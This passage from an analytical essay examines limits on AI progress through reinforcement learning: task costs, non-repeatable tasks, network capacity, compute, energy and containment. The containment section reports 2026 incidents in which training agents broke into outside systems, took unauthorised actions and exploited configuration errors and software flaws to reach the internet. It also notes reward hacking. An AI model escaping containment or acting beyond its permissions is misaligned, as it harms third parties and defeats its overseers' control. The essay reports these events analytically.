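= 500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 × 5
= $2,400

In August 2025, they were seeing attempts of about 100,000 tokens and expected the length to grow fivefold in a year. The estimate uses the price customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. It takes the figure of 64 attempts from the training of DeepSeek's R1 and assumes that a laboratory uses each task in five training runs. Each run therefore costs $480 per task.

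Erdil and colleagues argue that computing and data complement each other, so a laboratory that spends $2,400 on computing to train on a $100 task wastes much of the $2,400. They predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments and would profit if customers believed this, though the argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it.

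Greenblatt agrees with the direction of the argument but thinks it overstates spending on the average environment by a factor of ten or more. Laboratories also train on many shorter tasks, and the price they charge customers may be three times what the computing costs them. At $5 per million tokens and 100,000 tokens per attempt, the formula gives $160 instead of $2,400. He accepts that the hardest software tasks may justify much higher spending.

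These figures suggest that the supply of good tasks will bind before computing does. At $2,400 each, a million tasks would require $2.4 billion of computing over their lifetime. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly eight times as much. On Mechanize's numbers, then, OpenAI could afford to train on a million good tasks, although the same budget has to cover pretraining and experiments. By comparison, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from public repositories to train V3.2.

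Computing becomes a tighter limit if attempts keep getting longer. Another fivefold increase in length would raise the cost of practising a million tasks to $12 billion, unless the price per token fell. Longer attempts also provide less information per token.

Longer attempts take more time as well as more money. At 100 tokens per second, an agent needs about 83 minutes to write 500,000 tokens. Extra chips allow more attempts at once but do little to shorten each one. If each of 1,000 updates had to wait for a new set of attempts, the run would take at least 58 days. Developers can reduce the delay by updating the model while attempts are still running, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself.

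Generating text also depends heavily on fast memory. ChinaTalk cites a study in which generating rollouts, the model's attempts at a task, took more than 70% of reinforcement learning time. Chinese chips are especially short of this memory, so Chinese laboratories may already face a computing limit that their American competitors can still postpone.

### What if an attempt can't be repeated?

One way to avoid relying on an unreliable judge is to reward real results, such as whether a business makes a profit. But in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task with checkable results also has to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of agents can attempt it at the same time from exactly the same starting point.

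His evidence is that AI had progressed more slowly at using ordinary websites and programs than at coding. A developer can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item from an online shop, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon will notice and block them. With coding, each agent can have its own copy of the repository.

Patel acknowledges other possible causes, including a shortage of good images and video in pretraining. He expects progress in computer use to speed up once AI can build accurate copies of websites and programs. Website owners can make copying harder. Kourabi and Patel report, for example, that Google has tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail.

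Court cases, elections and new companies are much harder to copy, because their outcomes depend on other people and on events outside any simulator. If an agent needs 64 attempts at building a business and each takes a year, running them one after another would take 64 years. A developer could run all 64 at once, but would need 64 sets of customers and investors, and the businesses might compete with one another. Even then, the developer could update the model only once a year.

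The results would also be difficult to learn from. When a coding agent fails, a developer can restart it from the same point, change one action and see whether the outcome improves. Nobody can rerun a lost election with a different speech and everything else the same, and by the next election the voters and issues have changed.

Slow feedback mainly slows learning. In practice, it caps what an agent can learn when conditions change so quickly that lessons go out of date before the agent has collected enough of them. A crude simulator might help with parts of the work, such as negotiating a contract, but the agent would also learn the simulator's errors.

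The best remedy would be an agent that learns more from each attempt. People start companies and run campaigns with at most a few tries, so many repetitions aren't necessary in principle. Patel suggests that models should learn from everyday use, which exposes them to real organisations and to their own mistakes. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing goes to running models for users and currently does little to improve them. Practice in repeatable environments may also teach a model to learn quickly, as it did for AdA, but transferring that ability from simulated worlds to politics or business would be a much larger step.

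### Can one network learn it all?

A network has a finite number of parameters, so it can store only a finite amount. A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 16 gigabytes. Making 64 attempts at each of a million tasks produces at most 64 million bits of pass-or-fail reward, or 8 megabytes, so the rewards alone wouldn't come close to filling the network.

The limit is closer than this comparison suggests. Knowledge from pretraining already occupies much of the network, and the network can't use every bit efficiently. Its size also restricts how much calculation it can do before choosing each token. That may be why the larger model in Khatri and colleagues' experiments had a higher ceiling on the same mathematics problems.

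Even so, a network of fixed size can keep improving for a long time. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from training after pretraining. If they are right, GPT-4o had a great deal of unused capacity when it was first released.

Different tasks can also interfere with one another, because they share the same parameters. Let g(A) be the direction in which the parameters should move to improve task A most quickly, and g(B) the same for task B. After a small step of size η along g(A), the score on B changes by about

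η × g(A) · g(B)

The dot product is positive if the two directions are similar, so practising A also improves B. It is close to zero if the tasks are unrelated and negative if they conflict. For example, a coding task might reward long explanations while a customer-service task rewards short replies. Unless the model learns to tell the two situations apart, each update for one task undoes part of the last update for the other.

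When Xi and colleagues trained a model only in a grid world, its shopping score fell, probably in part because of interference. Training on many tasks together reduces the problem, because each update then has to balance them. Developers can also choose tasks that share skills, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended, although this gives up some variety. A larger network has more room to handle conflicting tasks separately.

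A network can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its combined input is negative. If training makes that input always negative, small changes to the unit's parameters no longer affect its output, and the unit stops learning. Parameters can also become so large that an ordinary update hardly changes them.

Developers can reset inactive units, start again from an earlier version of the model, or train a fresh network to imitate the old one. These remedies suit a laboratory that releases a new model every few months, but they would be less convenient for an agent that had to learn continuously on the job for years. Patel's remedy for slow feedback would therefore make plasticity more important.

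All of these problems can cap a given network's performance. Developers can usually raise the cap with a larger or fresh network, and then the cost of computing becomes the limit.

### Keeping agents inside the environment

In 2026, safety problems interrupted reinforcement training at two leading laboratories. During an internal test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic also paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Both companies identified their training environments as part of the problem, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

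Anthropic paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

In September, OpenAI again paused reinforcement training of its most advanced models, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, so the company repaired the flaws and tightened its restrictions. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in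 OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic then delayed a different stage of training, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It may extend the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and planned to clean up its training environments, according to *Anthropic主动给AI踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技.

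Containment conflicts with some of the other remedies. A realistic environment may need a live connection to websites or company software, but each connection also gives the agent a possible way out. Cutting off the internet makes the environment safer but less realistic. More capable agents are also better at finding flaws in containment, so protection adequate for one generation may not hold the next.

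A single pause delays progress without changing its later rate. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and some of its other work continued. A mandatory wait in every generation would have a larger effect. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Dario Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors.

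Under the feedback equation with r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the time between generations could shrink towards zero. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year. Growth would then be at most exponential, unless each generation brought a larger proportional improvement than the last. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, believes that neither a 14-day wait nor one of 60 to 90 days would adequately contain the risk.

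### Chips, power and the limits of physics

More computing requires more chips, electricity and data centers. If the world's stock of AI computing keeps doubling every seven months, as it has since 2022, it will grow tenfold in just under two years. If chips didn't become more efficient, their electricity use would grow tenfold too. New chip factories and power stations usually take years to build, even for a company with unlimited money.

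Better chips and software can postpone the shortage by getting more computing from each unit of electricity. If the power supply grows by 20% a year and efficiency by 50%, usable computing grows by 80%, because 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. That is much slower than doubling every seven months, or about 230% a year. A shortage of chips or power would therefore slow progress before it stopped it.

Energy and matter set the final limits. Earth receives about 174 million gigawatts of sunlight. A computing system that started at 1 gigawatt could double its power consumption about 27 times before it needed all of that sunlight, which would take 16 years at one doubling every seven months. Waste heat would become a serious problem long before then. More efficient chips could provide further doublings of computation, though physics also limits their efficiency.

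Expansion into space would help for a time but couldn't sustain exponential growth. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually outpaces any fixed power of time.

Growth must therefore end, as Yudkowsky accepted, but these limits are too distant to help much in predicting whether AI will stop improving near human ability or far beyond it.

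### Which limits come first?

The order below is a judgement based on conditions at the end of 2026. More than one limit can bind at once because laboratories and kinds of work differ. For example, a company may have plenty of coding tasks but no good way to grade legal advice.

| When | Limit | Caps the level or slows the rate? | What could ease it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | Building and checking good environments | Slows the rate | Better quality control, automatic construction |
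| **Now** | Reward hacking | Slows the rate, and can cap the level if graders don't improve | Stronger tests, monitoring, removal of faulty tasks |
| **Now** | Work that no program can check | Caps the level near what the judges can recognise | Expert criteria, checkable parts, real results |
| **Now, at intervals** | Containment | Slows the rate | Better isolation and monitoring |
| **Next** (perhaps now in China) | Computing for longer attempts | Slows the rate | More chips, cheaper tokens, better algorithms |
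| **Next** | Work that can't be replayed | Slows the rate, and can cap the level where conditions change quickly | Better simulators, learning from fewer attempts |
| **Next** | Capacity, interference and loss of plasticity | Caps the level of a given network | Larger or fresh networks, mixed training |
| **Next** | Supply of chips and power | Slows the rate | New factories and power stations, higher efficiency |
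| **Distant** | Energy and matter | Caps the level | Greater efficiency, expansion into space, both only for a time |
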